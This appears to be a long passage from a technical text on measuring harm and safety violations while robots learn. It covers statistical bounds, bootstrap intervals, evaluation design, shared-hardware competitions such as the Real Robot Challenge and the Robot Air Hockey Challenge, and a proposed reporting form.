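In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most papers had used three or five runs. They found that a study would have needed 50 to 100 runs to precisely estimate the median score across games, the usual summary. They also reanalyzed published results on six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

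One of their remedies is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A single extreme run barely affects it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. The following results are for eight hypothetical runs of the plug arm.

| | Eight runs | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success (%) | 20, 78, 80, 81, 83, 84, 86, 88 | 75 | 82 |
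| Violations in training | 102, 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 10 | 25 | 14.5 |

The interquartile mean of 82% fairly describes a typical successful run. For violations, however, the same calculation discards the run with 102 hard pushes, which accounted for half of all violations. Interquartile means therefore suit performance much better than harm. For harm, a study should give the mean and the worst run, or better still every run's total. A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, shows these totals in a graph by plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, it would show that one run in eight had more than 20 violations.

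Their intervals come from the bootstrap, which uses the data in place of new experiments. For the violation totals above, a program would:

1. Draw eight totals at random from the eight, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate their mean.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

The resulting interval is wide, roughly 13 to 48, because some draws omit the bad run and others include it three times.

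With several tasks, the program draws runs separately within each task and then combines the scores, so five runs on each of eight tasks provide 40 scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that this worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. On a single task, three runs allow only 27 equally likely draws. One of these picks the highest run three times, and another picks the lowest three times. Each makes up 3.7% of the draws, more than the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. For totals of 10, 14 and 18, it is 10 to 18, whereas the interval from Student's t-distribution is 4 to 24. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default but suggests checking whether the data suit Student's t-distribution, since the bootstrap generally needs more runs.

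Giving every method the same fixed seeds does not remove the need for more runs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the chosen seeds may favor some algorithms, and that graphics processors can produce different results from the same seed.

### What zero violations proves

A perfect record has no spread, so the usual formulas would give an interval of zero width. There is a simple alternative for a finished policy. If it has a probability $p$ of a violation in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

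$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that injures someone on one attempt in 20 could plausibly complete 50 trials without an injury. Ruling out an injury rate of 1% takes 299 injury-free trials, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

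A clean record is also weak evidence that one policy is safer than another. One violation in 50 trials, instead of none, raises the upper bound on the violation rate only from 5.8% to 9.1%, so a single accident shouldn't decide a ranking. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same calculation, distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 trials per policy.

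### Why the bound fails during learning

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure tests as well established in engineering, and notes that the simple version assumes the same probability of failure on every run. This assumption is reasonable for a batch of identical parts or a fixed policy, but not for a robot that is still learning, because its policy keeps changing.

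If a run has 100 episodes without a violation, the formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk per episode. But the policy might have been perfectly safe for 90 episodes, until an update made it crash in one episode out of five. It would still have an 11% chance of getting through the last ten episodes without a crash. The bound is correct for the average risk over all 100 episodes, which was 2%, but the policy now on the robot has a risk of 20%, and the next update could raise or lower that.

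Trials during learning also depend on each other. Successive episodes share a policy, worn gears and often a similar starting position, so one safe episode makes the next more likely to be safe. Time steps within an episode depend on each other even more. A run of 40,000 safe steps therefore doesn't justify claiming a violation rate below 0.0075% per step, as 40,000 independent trials would.

It is hard to show that trials are independent. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) checked whether a robot that practices on its own is more likely to fail just after a failure. It found no sign of this, but had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

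The safest unit to count is the whole training run. If five independent runs contain no violation, the formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of runs that would contain one, and ten such runs lower it to 26%. These bounds are high, but they apply to what a laboratory about to train its own robot would want to know, which is the chance of a violation during its run.

Along with this bound, a study can report the number of violations in each run, when they happened, and the exposure in steps and hours. It can then freeze the final policy and test it in separate trials, where the original formula applies. Methods that learn in rounds can do this during training. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept the policy fixed within each round of data collection, partly so that each round's outcomes would describe a single policy.

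A bootstrap used to compute intervals should resample whole runs rather than single episodes. It should also keep trials that share a setup together, as *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) does by resampling blocks of trials with the same instruction and layout.

### Drift and operators on real robots

A simulator can start every trial from exactly the same state, but on a robot, batteries run down, motors warm up, gears wear and the light changes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, the policy failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If its true success rate were still 65%, eight failures in eight trials would happen about once in 4,400 sets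 of eight. The team could detect the change only because it had matched the starting positions.

The person who resets the scene can affect the results. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Testers who wanted the policy to do well learned where to place the objects and got better results, while complete newcomers got less stable results. The remedy was to lay a reference photograph over the live camera image and have the tester move the objects until the two matched. This gave steadier results than relying on experienced testers.

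Results on real robots do not always vary this much. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) reports that learning from scratch was highly repeatable across runs of several hours, at different times and on different robots, after the experimenters had dealt with variable time delays and a poor choice of actions.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand, matching the starting conditions, and choosing an evaluator who did not give the demonstrations. They also recommend alternating between policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. Ankile and colleagues did this on three robot-arm tasks. The operator arranged the objects, every policy ran from that arrangement under an anonymous label, and the labels changed for the next arrangement. Changes in lighting and motor temperature therefore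 affected all the policies about equally.

Shared starting positions also make it possible to detect a difference with fewer trials. Suppose two policies each run from the same 50 positions, and policy A succeeds 34 times and policy B 25 times. In a test that ignores the pairing, equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. Suppose also that both policies succeeded from 22 positions and both failed from 13. Only the other 15 positions can distinguish them, and A alone succeeded from 12 of those. McNemar's test uses only these 15 positions, and equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven 3.5% of the time.

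A laboratory that can't reproduce another's conditions can still compare policies at its own site. *RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, has them compare two policies at a time without knowing which is which, and combines the results into one ranking.

### The order of training runs

All this guidance concerns finished policies, which a laboratory can swap within seconds. Training runs take an hour or more, so a study of safe exploration has to alternate between methods one whole run at a time. In a hypothetical example, methods A and B are equally good, and wear adds one fall to each successive run.

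| Order of eight runs | Extra falls per run for B |
|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 4 |
| ABABABAB | 1 |
| ABBAABBA | 0 |

Doing all of A's runs first would make B look much worse. The last order cancels the effect of steady wear exactly, but it could still coincide with another pattern, such as a motor that is always cold in the first run of the day. Choosing the order at random within each pair of runs guards against such patterns on average.

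A problem peculiar to this field is that a reckless method can damage the robot that the cautious method uses next, and randomizing the order of runs doesn't solve it. The laboratory should inspect the robot and replace worn parts between runs, and record each repair. It can also test one fixed reference policy at the start of every session to check for drift. Ankile and colleagues tested one of their policies in three sessions on a nut-threading task, and it succeeded 29, 23 and 25 times out of 50. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, so there was no sign of a large drift.

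Blinding the operator is harder during training than in a short test, because someone who watches a robot for an hour may well guess which method is running. The operator also decides when to press the emergency stop, so a fixed rule for stopping matters more during training.

Robot time is scarce, so a team may want to end a comparison as soon as the difference is clear. Sequential tests allow this because they account for repeated checks, provided that the team adopts the stopping rule beforehand. Checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first clear difference produces far more than 5% false alarms. Sequential tests save more trials when the outcome is a graded score rather than success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which 18 graded trials settled a comparison that would have taken 80 yes/no trials. For the plug arm,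 peak contact force could serve as the score, and a laboratory could then detect a difference in safety with fewer hard pushes.

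## Competitions on shared robots

Few laboratories have enough robot time to train every method ten times, and no two have quite the same robot, table and lighting. Competitions on shared hardware reduce both problems because one organizer maintains the robots and runs every team's program in the same way. The Real Robot Challenge gave outside teams many hours on real robots but scored them only on how well they did the task. The Robot Air Hockey Challenge scored safety, but almost entirely in simulation.

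### How the Real Robot Challenge works

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, hosted the challenge in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Its robot, the TriFinger, has three fingers that push, grasp and lift small objects in a circular arena. Each finger has three joints, so a program controls nine motors and can send them torques or target angles up to 1,000 times per second.

Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues (2021), in *Real Robot Challenge*, liken the system to a computing cluster:

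1. A team submits its code over the internet.
2. The system picks one of the robots at random, starts it and runs the code.
3. The code reads joint angles, speeds, torques and fingertip forces 1,000 times per second. It also gets images from three cameras ten times per second, along with an estimate of the object's position.
4. A background process records every reading and every action.
5. The team downloads the log and can use it to improve the policy before submitting again.

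Teams can automate this whole cycle, so a reinforcement learning program can train on the robots with nobody in the room.

Bauer and colleagues wanted the robots to survive even unpredictable algorithms. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes protections that include sturdy parts, limits on motor torque and joint range, and an automatic self-test after each run. The fingers also reset the scene by moving the cube back toward the center of the arena. No operator has to place the cube or decide when to press an emergency stop, which removes two sources of bias. The robots ran unsupervised for hundreds of hours during the first two rounds with almost no hardware or software failures.

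The robots share a design but aren't identical. One team in the 2022 round pointed out that small manufacturing errors can change the friction and finger dimensions. The organizers therefore evaluated submissions on several robots. In 2022, they drew a list of random goals for each robot and ran every team's code on the same lists, so a stiff joint on one robot would affect all teams.

### A score based on distance

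Each round began in simulation, and the teams that did well there gained access to the robots. In 2020, the task was to move an object from the center of the arena to a random goal and keep it there. If orientation didn't matter, the reward at each step was $-e$, where

$$e = \frac12\left(\frac{\sqrt{(x_g - x_a)^2 + (y_g - y_a)^2}}{0.39} + \frac{|z_g - z_a|}{0.1}\right).$$

The subscript $g$ marks the goal position and $a$ the object's actual position, both in meters. The arena is 0.39 meters across, and the greatest expected height is 0.1 meters.

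A cube that is 3.9 centimeters to one side of its goal and 1 centimeter too low has an error of 0.1. An episode usually lasted two minutes, or 120,000 steps, so an episode with the cube there throughout would score −12,000. The goals had four levels of difficulty, from pushing the object along the table to lifting it and matching an orientation. The total score weighted each level's average by its number, so the hardest level counted four times as much as the easiest.

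The formula has no terms for force, impacts or dropped objects. A drop lowers the score only because it keeps the object away from its goal until the robot picks it up again.

### The rounds of 2020 and 2021

Seven teams advanced to the robots in 2020, where they made thousands of submissions and used about 250 hours of robot time. The winners relied on hand-designed movements and a state machine, a set of rules for switching between them. The best team, under the pseudonym ardentstork, scored −124,221 with a 65-millimeter cube. The runner-up, troubledhare, scored −219,182.

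For the last phase, the organizers replaced the cube with a narrow block that was harder to grasp. Ardentstork won again, but troubledhare fell to sixth of seven. The tracking software couldn't reliably measure how far this block had turned around its long axis, so the organizers left that rotation out of the score. A safety measure based on the same tracking would need to be checked for similar errors.

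In 2021, teams had to move the cube through a series of goals, most of which lasted ten seconds. The winner, thriftysnipe, used reinforcement learning with little task-specific knowledge and had a median score of −11,586. Decimalswift came second with −14,714, using an extended version of a hand-designed approach from the previous year. No team succeeded at the last stage, in which the robot had to arrange 25 dice in a pattern.

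The two leading policies of 2021 balanced speed and grip differently. Decimalswift's robot held the cube firmly and rarely dropped it, but moved slowly. Thriftysnipe's moved very fast and dropped the cube more often, but recovered quickly. Bauer and colleagues observe that the learned policy favored speed because moving faster improved its results despite the extra mistakes. This is a good strategy when drops do no harm. If the object were a glass, each drop would be a violation, and the ranking might well reverse.

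Arthur Allshire and colleagues reported in 2021 that a policy trained in simulation moved the cube to the required position and orientation in 83% of attempts on a remote TriFinger. All exploration took place in simulation, so the success rate doesn't show how safely the learning algorithm would have explored on the robot.

### The 2022 round: learning from recordings

In 2022, teams had to learn from recorded data alone. The organizers provided 72 hours of data from real robots, covering two tasks. Push meant moving a cube to a goal on the arena floor, and Lift meant holding it in the air at a given position and orientation. Each task had two datasets, one expert and one mixed. The expert data came from fully trained policies. In the mixed data, half the recordings came from the expert and half from a weaker policy with random noise added to its actions. The organizers had trained all these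 policies in simulation.

Teams could use only one dataset at a time and could not program any behavior by hand. They tested their policies on a cluster of seven TriFingers and received scores, related statistics and videos, but not sensor logs, because those would have given them extra training data. Each job on the cluster took about four minutes and covered nine Push episodes or six Lift episodes. The teams submitted 1,660 jobs, or about 110 hours of robot time.

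The table gives average returns. The top row shows the policies that produced the recordings.

| Policy | Push, expert data | Push, mixed data | Lift, expert data | Lift, mixed data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded policies | 660 | 429 | 1,064 | 851 | 751 |
| excludedrice | 624 | 635 | 956 | 923 | 785 |
| decimalcurlew | 639 | 613 | 841 | 717 | 703 |
| superiordinosaur | 618 | 575 | 856 | 571 | 655 |
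| jealousjaguar | 639 | 561 | 855 | 506 | 640 |

The winning team, excludedrice, trained a classifier to pick out the expert's episodes in the mixed data and then imitated them. It was the only team to beat the average of the recorded policies. On the hardest combination, Lift with mixed data, its return was only 29% higher than decimalcurlew's, but its policy finished with the cube close enough to the goal in 46% of episodes, compared with 13% for decimalcurlew.

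This round compared learning methods much better than the earlier two because every team learned from the same data. Gürtler and colleagues also list results for standard algorithms on that data. One of these algorithms, CRR, averaged 714, slightly above the second-place team.

### Harm during learning, and access today

Harm done during learning did not affect the rankings in any round. The 2020 and 2021 rankings used only the task reward, measured in separate evaluations of the submitted code, so even weeks of slamming the fingers into the arena floor beforehand would not have lowered a program's score. The 2022 ranking also used the task reward, with the quality of the written report as a secondary criterion for teams with close scores. Teams learned from recordings that year, so their programs did not explore on the robots. The noisy policy had already done so when the organizers collected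 the data, and any wear it caused did not affect any team's score.

Researchers could still use the logs from 2020 to study harm. Bauer and colleagues published 10,278 episodes from the two real-robot phases, including the runs that teams made during development. Each episode contains the commands, joint torques and fingertip forces. Researchers could choose a force limit and count how often each episode exceeded it. To measure safe exploration, they would also have to establish which episodes came from each method's training.

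The platform still appears to be open. On its page *The TriFinger Robots*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems offers remote access to eight robots to researchers who send a short proposal and estimate how much time they need. The page is undated and cites nothing later than 2022, so it would be wise to confirm that access is still available before planning a study. The institute also publishes instructions for building a simpler version with the same motors and software, which would let a laboratory repeat an experiment on its own hardware.

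### Air hockey with penalty points

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge took place at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster et al., 2024) describes a table with two KUKA arms, each with seven joints and a mallet at the end. The game requires fast movements in a small space, where a mistake can drive the mallet into the table.

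Teams developed their programs in an ideal simulator and submitted them to a modified one. The modified simulator added noise, pushed the puck off course, sometimes lost track of it, and gave the arm slightly different physical properties. Each team could test once a day and download the resulting data. The organizers intended the modified simulator to stand in for a real robot that teams have little access to.

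In the qualifying stage of the Robot Air Hockey Challenge, programs attempted three tasks: hitting the puck into a goal, defending against a shot, and preparing the puck for a shot by moving it away from the edge. Each task had 1,000 episodes of up to ten seconds. The competition's *Evaluation* page lists the penalties for breaking a constraint.

| Constraint | Penalty points | Why it matters on the real arm |
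|---|---|---|
| Mallet stays within the table's edges and within 2 cm of its surface | 3 | A bad command could damage the table, mallet or motors |
| Joint angles stay within their limits | 2 | The emergency brake stops the arm |
| Joint speeds stay within their limits | 1 | The arm's controller won't exceed them |
| Each command takes less than 0.02 seconds to compute | 0.5 to 2 | The arm needs a new command 50 times per second |

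The points thus roughly reflect the consequences of each type of violation. But each type counts only once per episode, so a mallet that strays for a single step receives the same 3-point penalty as one that strays for all 500. The downloaded data include constraint values for every step, so a team can also measure the severity and duration of violations, which don't affect the score.

A program with up to 500 penalty points over 1,000 episodes is classed as deployable, one with up to 1,500 as improvable, and one with more than 1,500 as non-deployable. In the overall ranking, a team's class is based on the task where it has the most penalty points. All deployable teams rank above all improvable ones, and teams within a class are ordered by success rate.

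These limits are fairly loose. A program could send the mallet out of bounds in 166 of the 1,000 episodes, collect 498 points and still be deployable. The 1,000 episodes represent 2.8 hours, so that is about one such violation per minute. A program that never broke a physical constraint but was slightly late with a command in every episode would score almost the same, 500, while posing much less risk to the table.

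### How the third-best score came seventh

A team from the Polytechnic University of Milan, RL3_polimi, had the following results.

| Task | Success rate | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 22.7% | 920 |
| Defend | 61.6% | 1.5 |
| Prepare | 36.2% | 329 |

Liu and colleagues describe the overall score as a plain mean of the success rates, but the published scores fit a weighted average, with 40% each for hitting and defending and 20% for preparing. For RL3_polimi, this gives

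$$0.4 \times 22.7 + 0.4 \times 61.6 + 0.2 \times 36.2 = 41.0 .$$

The team's score was the third-highest of the 11 qualified teams, but its 920 penalty points for hitting put it in the "improvable" category, so all six "deployable" teams ranked above it. One of those six, Kalash Jain, had an overall score of 9.5, with no goals and no penalty points.

Penalties also depended heavily on the method. RL3_polimi trained its defending policy using SAC with ATACOM, a technique that converts a learner's actions into ones that respect the constraints. This policy collected 1.5 penalty points in 1,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues blame the team's poor safety on its rule-based controllers, whose automatically tuned settings worked badly in unfamiliar conditions. Among the organizers' own baselines, one that used ATACOM had 33 penalty points and a score of 27.8, while another that used conventional planning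 had 352.5 penalty points and a score of 28.5.

With sharp class boundaries, as with the cost limit of 25 in simulated benchmarks, a few more violations can change how a method is classified. GXU-LIPE came third with 475.5 penalty points, but nine more episodes with the mallet out of bounds would have moved it to the improvable class and down to seventh place.

### Winning a match 2–57

The organizers' slides, *Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2023), report that 47 teams registered, 11 qualified and seven played in the tournament, which was also in simulation. Each match lasted 15 minutes, equivalent to 90 episodes, and the organizers scaled the class limits down to 45 and 135 points. Under the rules in *Challenge Details*, a non-deployable program lost the match whatever the score, but an improvable one was at no disadvantage.

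AJoy won five matches in this way. The opponent outscored it in every one of them.

| Opponent | Round | Score, AJoy first | Opponent's penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL3_polimi | 1 | 2–18 | 217.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | 1 | 2–57 | 238.5 |
| GXU-LIPE | 1 | 4–30 | 294 |
| GXU-LIPE | 2 | 0–41 | 277 |
| CONFIRMTEAM | 2 | 1–49 | 299.5 |

AJoy stayed within the deployable limit in all 11 of its matches and finished fourth. Air-HocKIT's high penalties came from a fault in the code that switched between skills. The team fixed the fault between rounds and won its rematch with AJoy 94–1, with only 12 penalty points. The penalties therefore reflected a real defect and gave the team a strong reason to repair it.

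However, the rule did not make the tournament a contest for the safest program. AiRLIHockey won all 11 of its matches and scored 270 goals to its opponents' eight. It had between 54 and 78 penalty points in each match, so it was never deployable by the organizers' standard. It is hard to judge how much this matters from the totals alone, because slightly late commands in all 90 episodes would account for 45 points, while 18 to 26 episodes with the mallet out of bounds would account for all or nearly all of a match's total. Publishing the points for each constraint separately would settle the question.

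AiRLIHockey's program planned its movements with model predictive control and used learning mainly to predict the puck's path and choose shots quickly. SpaceR came second, using model-based reinforcement learning to train a single policy for the whole game against earlier versions of itself. Air-HocKIT came third with five separately trained PPO policies and a hand-written state machine.

### What failed on the KUKA arms

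The organizers ran the top three programs on the real table and recorded two full games. The results did not affect the prizes, because the programs needed a lot of manual tuning and help from the organizers. All three teams did considerably worse than in simulation.

Delay was a large part of the problem. Reading the sensors, computing an action and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps. A mallet moving at 1 meter per second travels 4 centimeters in that time. Movements that were reasonable in simulation could therefore become unsafe on the real arm.

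Liu and colleagues added several protections:

- A gas spring, a flexible joint and a foam core let the mallet give way when it pressed against the table.
- Software checked each command before the arm carried it out, to prevent the mallet from hitting the table's surface or edges and to make sure that the arm could reach the required speed.
- Another controller made small corrections to keep the mallet at the right height.
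- If a command arrived late, the arm continued at its last speed for up to 80 milliseconds instead of jerking to a halt.

The flexible joint sometimes caused the mallet to flip over. The safety software then lifted the mallet, returned the arm to its starting position and let the program resume. Less often, another safety problem forced the organizers to pause the game and move both robots back. Liu and colleagues do not report penalty points for the real games or count how often the software intervened. The games show that the programs could play on real arms with this protection, but not which program was safest.

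They conclude that testing in a modified simulator "closely predicts the results we can expect on real-world deployment". The evidence is limited. AiRLIHockey did best in both settings, but three programs and two games are too few to establish much about a ranking, and performance fell a lot on the real robots. The comparison also doesn't cover safety, since only the simulated matches have penalty scores.

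Liu and colleagues' other lessons have better support. Programs that used knowledge of geometry and the arm's movement generally kept to the constraints better than those that learned only from penalties. Penalties worked under familiar conditions but could fail badly under new ones. A single learned policy for the whole game could compete, but it did not match the winning program, whose structure was designed by hand. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that teams benefited from previous experience with robots, so the ranking partly reflects that experience.

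Later research on the same kind of setup has still needed safeguards. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adapts a general-purpose policy to air hockey and describes it as too dangerous to run on the real table without a safety layer. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports the largest constraint violation in each movement alongside the success rate, which measures severity in a way the competition's points do not.

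The Robot Air Hockey Challenge's later *Evaluation* rules add 3 points when the robot's elbow or wrist comes too close to the table. The competition's documentation now also lists real-world finals as a main stage. If the organizers counted violations and interventions in those finals, they could compare how safe the same programs are in simulation and on real robots.

### Other competitions and remote test services

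The 2022 IROS Safe Robot Learning Competition was based on safe-control-gym. Teams had to fly a quadrotor through a series of gates without collisions, despite uncertainty about the drone's properties and the gates' positions. This made safety part of the task, but it is different from counting every crash that occurs while developing a controller.

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym, run by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has simulated and real-robot stages. In the *3rd AI Olympics with RealAIGym at ICRA 2025*, the task is to swing a robot upright from any starting position while the organizers disturb it with large random pushes. This tests whether a policy can recover, which matters for safety, but the stated aim is a robust policy rather than few violations during learning.

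Remote evaluation services have focused on general-purpose policies for robot arms. RoboArena combines paired comparisons from many sites, where evaluators judge which policy did better. Evaluators may prefer the gentler policy, but their preferences don't measure the number of violations, and they may weigh a hard knock differently. AutoEval, a 2025 system from the University of California, Berkeley, runs submitted policies on robot arms, resets the scene and judges success automatically. Its main result is a success rate. Both services test policies after training, so neither measures the harm a method causes while it learns.

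### What shared hardware settles

Shared robots remove differences between laboratories, because every team works with the same sensors, friction and delays, and no team can choose a table that favors its own method. They could also solve the shortage of training runs. Eight robots running around the clock could complete up to 144 runs of 80 minutes each day, enough to train 14 methods with ten seeds each.

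Competitions have not used the robots in this way. A team normally submits one policy, which may be the best of many training runs, so the result is weak evidence of how well its method usually performs. Teams also differ in skill, practice time and prior knowledge. The first two rounds of the Real Robot Challenge did not restrict the algorithms, so they could show that a hand-designed program beat a learned one but not why.

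Protective limits make it possible to run unfamiliar code without supervision, but they create a problem specific to safe exploration, because even reckless exploration does little damage. If the fingers can withstand almost anything a program does, a cautious learner and a careless one will both finish without broken parts. As with a safety filter, the absence of damage depends on both the policy and the protection, so a laboratory with a more fragile robot can't assume that the method will be as harmless there.

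Organizers could set a second limit well inside the one that protects the hardware. For example, if the software cuts motor power at a fingertip force of 10 newtons, a competition could count every push above 5 newtons as a violation while the cutoff still protects the robot. The count would measure how well a method learns to respect a limit, but not how many parts it would break elsewhere, because that depends on how closely the chosen limit corresponds to damage.

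Most of what such a competition needs already exists. The TriFinger system can train a policy automatically and record every force, and the air hockey rules already combine penalties with task performance. Teams would submit learning code instead of finished policies. The organizers would start each program from the same policy, give it the same violation budget, and run it with several seeds. They would also need to limit practice runs, because a team could otherwise make its mistakes on the robots beforehand and submit a program that already avoids them.

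## What a report on a physical robot should contain

Most laboratories train robots on their own hardware, where no organizer keeps the conditions and scoring the same for everyone. Other researchers must therefore rely on the published paper to find out how much harm a robot did while learning. A one-page form with fixed fields would help, because an empty field is easier to notice than a number missing from twenty pages of text.

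### Eleven fields

A paper that compares several methods needs one form per method. The last column lists what goes wrong in a comparison if a field is left empty.

| Field | What to write | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and controller | Model, joints, delays, and how often the policy and the motor controller act | A faster controller can pass for a safer method |
| Constraint and sensor | The unsafe condition, its numerical limit and the sensor that detects it | Two counts may refer to different conditions, or one sensor may miss what the other catches |
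| Counting rule | Steps, events or severity, when a repeated contact is a new event, and any cost limit | The same log can produce very different totals |
| Prior knowledge | Models, recorded data, simulated training and any tuning on the robot | A good start can pass for good learning |
| Filter and interventions | How often the filter changed an action, and every human stop or rescue, with the reason | A policy that needs rescuing looks as safe as one that doesn't |
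| Robot hours and steps | Total time, time in motion and number of steps | Readers can't turn a count into a rate |
| Violations over time | The running total for each run | A burst of early damage looks the same as a steady trickle |
| Safety–performance curve | Performance at several numbers of violations | Readers can't compare methods at equal harm |
| Runs and trials | Independent training runs, and test trials per finished policy | Readers can't separate a better method from a lucky run |
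| Excluded runs and damage | Every abandoned run, with the reason, and every repair | The worst outcomes drop out of the averages |
| Raw logs | Time-stamped sensor readings, with proposed and executed actions | Nobody can recount under another rule |

Five recent papers are a useful test of the form. Three of the teams trained on a physical robot, one used a physical robot only to test finished policies, and one worked entirely in simulation.

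### Three teams that trained on the robot

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, taught a KUKA arm to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. They used ATACOM, the technique behind some of the safest programs in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge. It writes each limit as $k_i(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state, and adds a number $\mu_i$ for the room that is left:

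$$k_i(s) + \mu_i = 0, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0 .$$

ATACOM converts each of the learner's actions into a movement that keeps this equation true. Movement toward a limit shrinks as $\mu_i$ approaches zero, so the learner can try random actions without crossing the limit. The conversion requires a model of how the arm moves and a formula for each limit. The arm had 21 limits: 14 on joint angles, five that kept the mallet over the table and at the right height, and two that kept other parts of the arm off the table.

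The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real arm it scored in only 12%, because the arm and the puck moved differently than in simulation. It then trained on the arm for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. The team tested it with 100 shots after every 500 episodes. The success rate fell at the first test but reached 71% by the last. A conventional planning program scored in 30% of attempts, although it hit the puck harder.

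The largest violation in the test episodes was close to zero, but that figure leaves out the 3,000 training episodes. In simulation, with a correct model of the arm, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the policy acted only 50 times per second and the arm didn't follow its commands exactly. At that rate, roughly three of the 3,000 episodes would contain a violation. The number on the real arm could easily be higher, since violations were generally more common when the model overestimated how fast the joints could move. The paper describes one training run on the arm, and no other safe learning method was tested on it.

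Wendl and colleagues used a method called SOOPER to keep their race car's average cost within the limit. SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. Before each action, it adds to that total a cautious estimate of the cost that would follow if the starting policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the starting policy takes over immediately. In simulation, these takeovers became rarer as training progressed. The paper's text doesn't give the number of takeovers on the real car.

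The cost at each step is

$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[\text{car within the radius of obstacle } i]\; E_t \;+\; \mathbf{1}[\text{car outside the arena}] ,$$

where $E_t$ is the car's kinetic energy. Hitting a tire at twice the speed therefore costs four times as much, which is a sensible way to measure severity. But a total of 10 could come from a hard crash or from ten steps outside the arena. No competing method ran on the car, so the hardware results compare SOOPER only with its own starting policy.

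In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, do the research. Eight agents, each with its own station of two robot arms, worked on tasks such as pushing a block into place, inserting pins into 4-millimeter holes and cutting a zip tie. People first helped the agents build an automatic reset, a success check and limits on the arms' movement. The agents then rewrote the training code and ran the robots unattended. Whenever an arm broke a limit, the software ended the trial as a failure and reset the scene. A cap on grip force made the gripper stall on a bad contact instead of damaging something.

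One robot took roughly five hours to master the block-pushing task, and eight robots took about two. On the pin task, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots working for two hours use 16 robot-hours, about three times what the single robot needed. The arms also stood idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and they spent a larger share of their time idle as the fleet grew.

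ENPIRE's software has to detect every broken limit to end the trial, so broken limits should be easy to count, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Readers can't work out the number from its success rates, because these count broken limits and ordinary failures together. Each attempt can also include up to eight retries, so a policy with a 99% success rate may still have made many bad contacts.

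### Two teams that didn't

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained policies in simulation and tested them on a race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Their starting point was domain randomization, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different physical properties. SPiDR raises the cost wherever those versions disagree about what will happen next:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a) .$$

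Here $v(s,a)$ is the variance of the predicted next states, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy is. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulator is unreliable. SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Plain domain randomization met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware.

On the Go1, As and colleagues set the cost to 1 on every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit. They chose this condition because the robot's joint sensors are accurate, whereas other quantities have to be estimated indirectly. The cost doesn't include falls. RAMU, a competing method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With ten trials for each of five policies, that would be 44 falls, which a reader who looked only at the joint cost could miss.

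SPiDR aims to be safe the first time a policy runs on the robot. But As and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by starting with a high value on the real system and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. They tested five values on the car, including zero. The final policy therefore depends partly on trials on the robot, even though the learning algorithm never used data from them. This is why the form's prior knowledge entry includes tuning.

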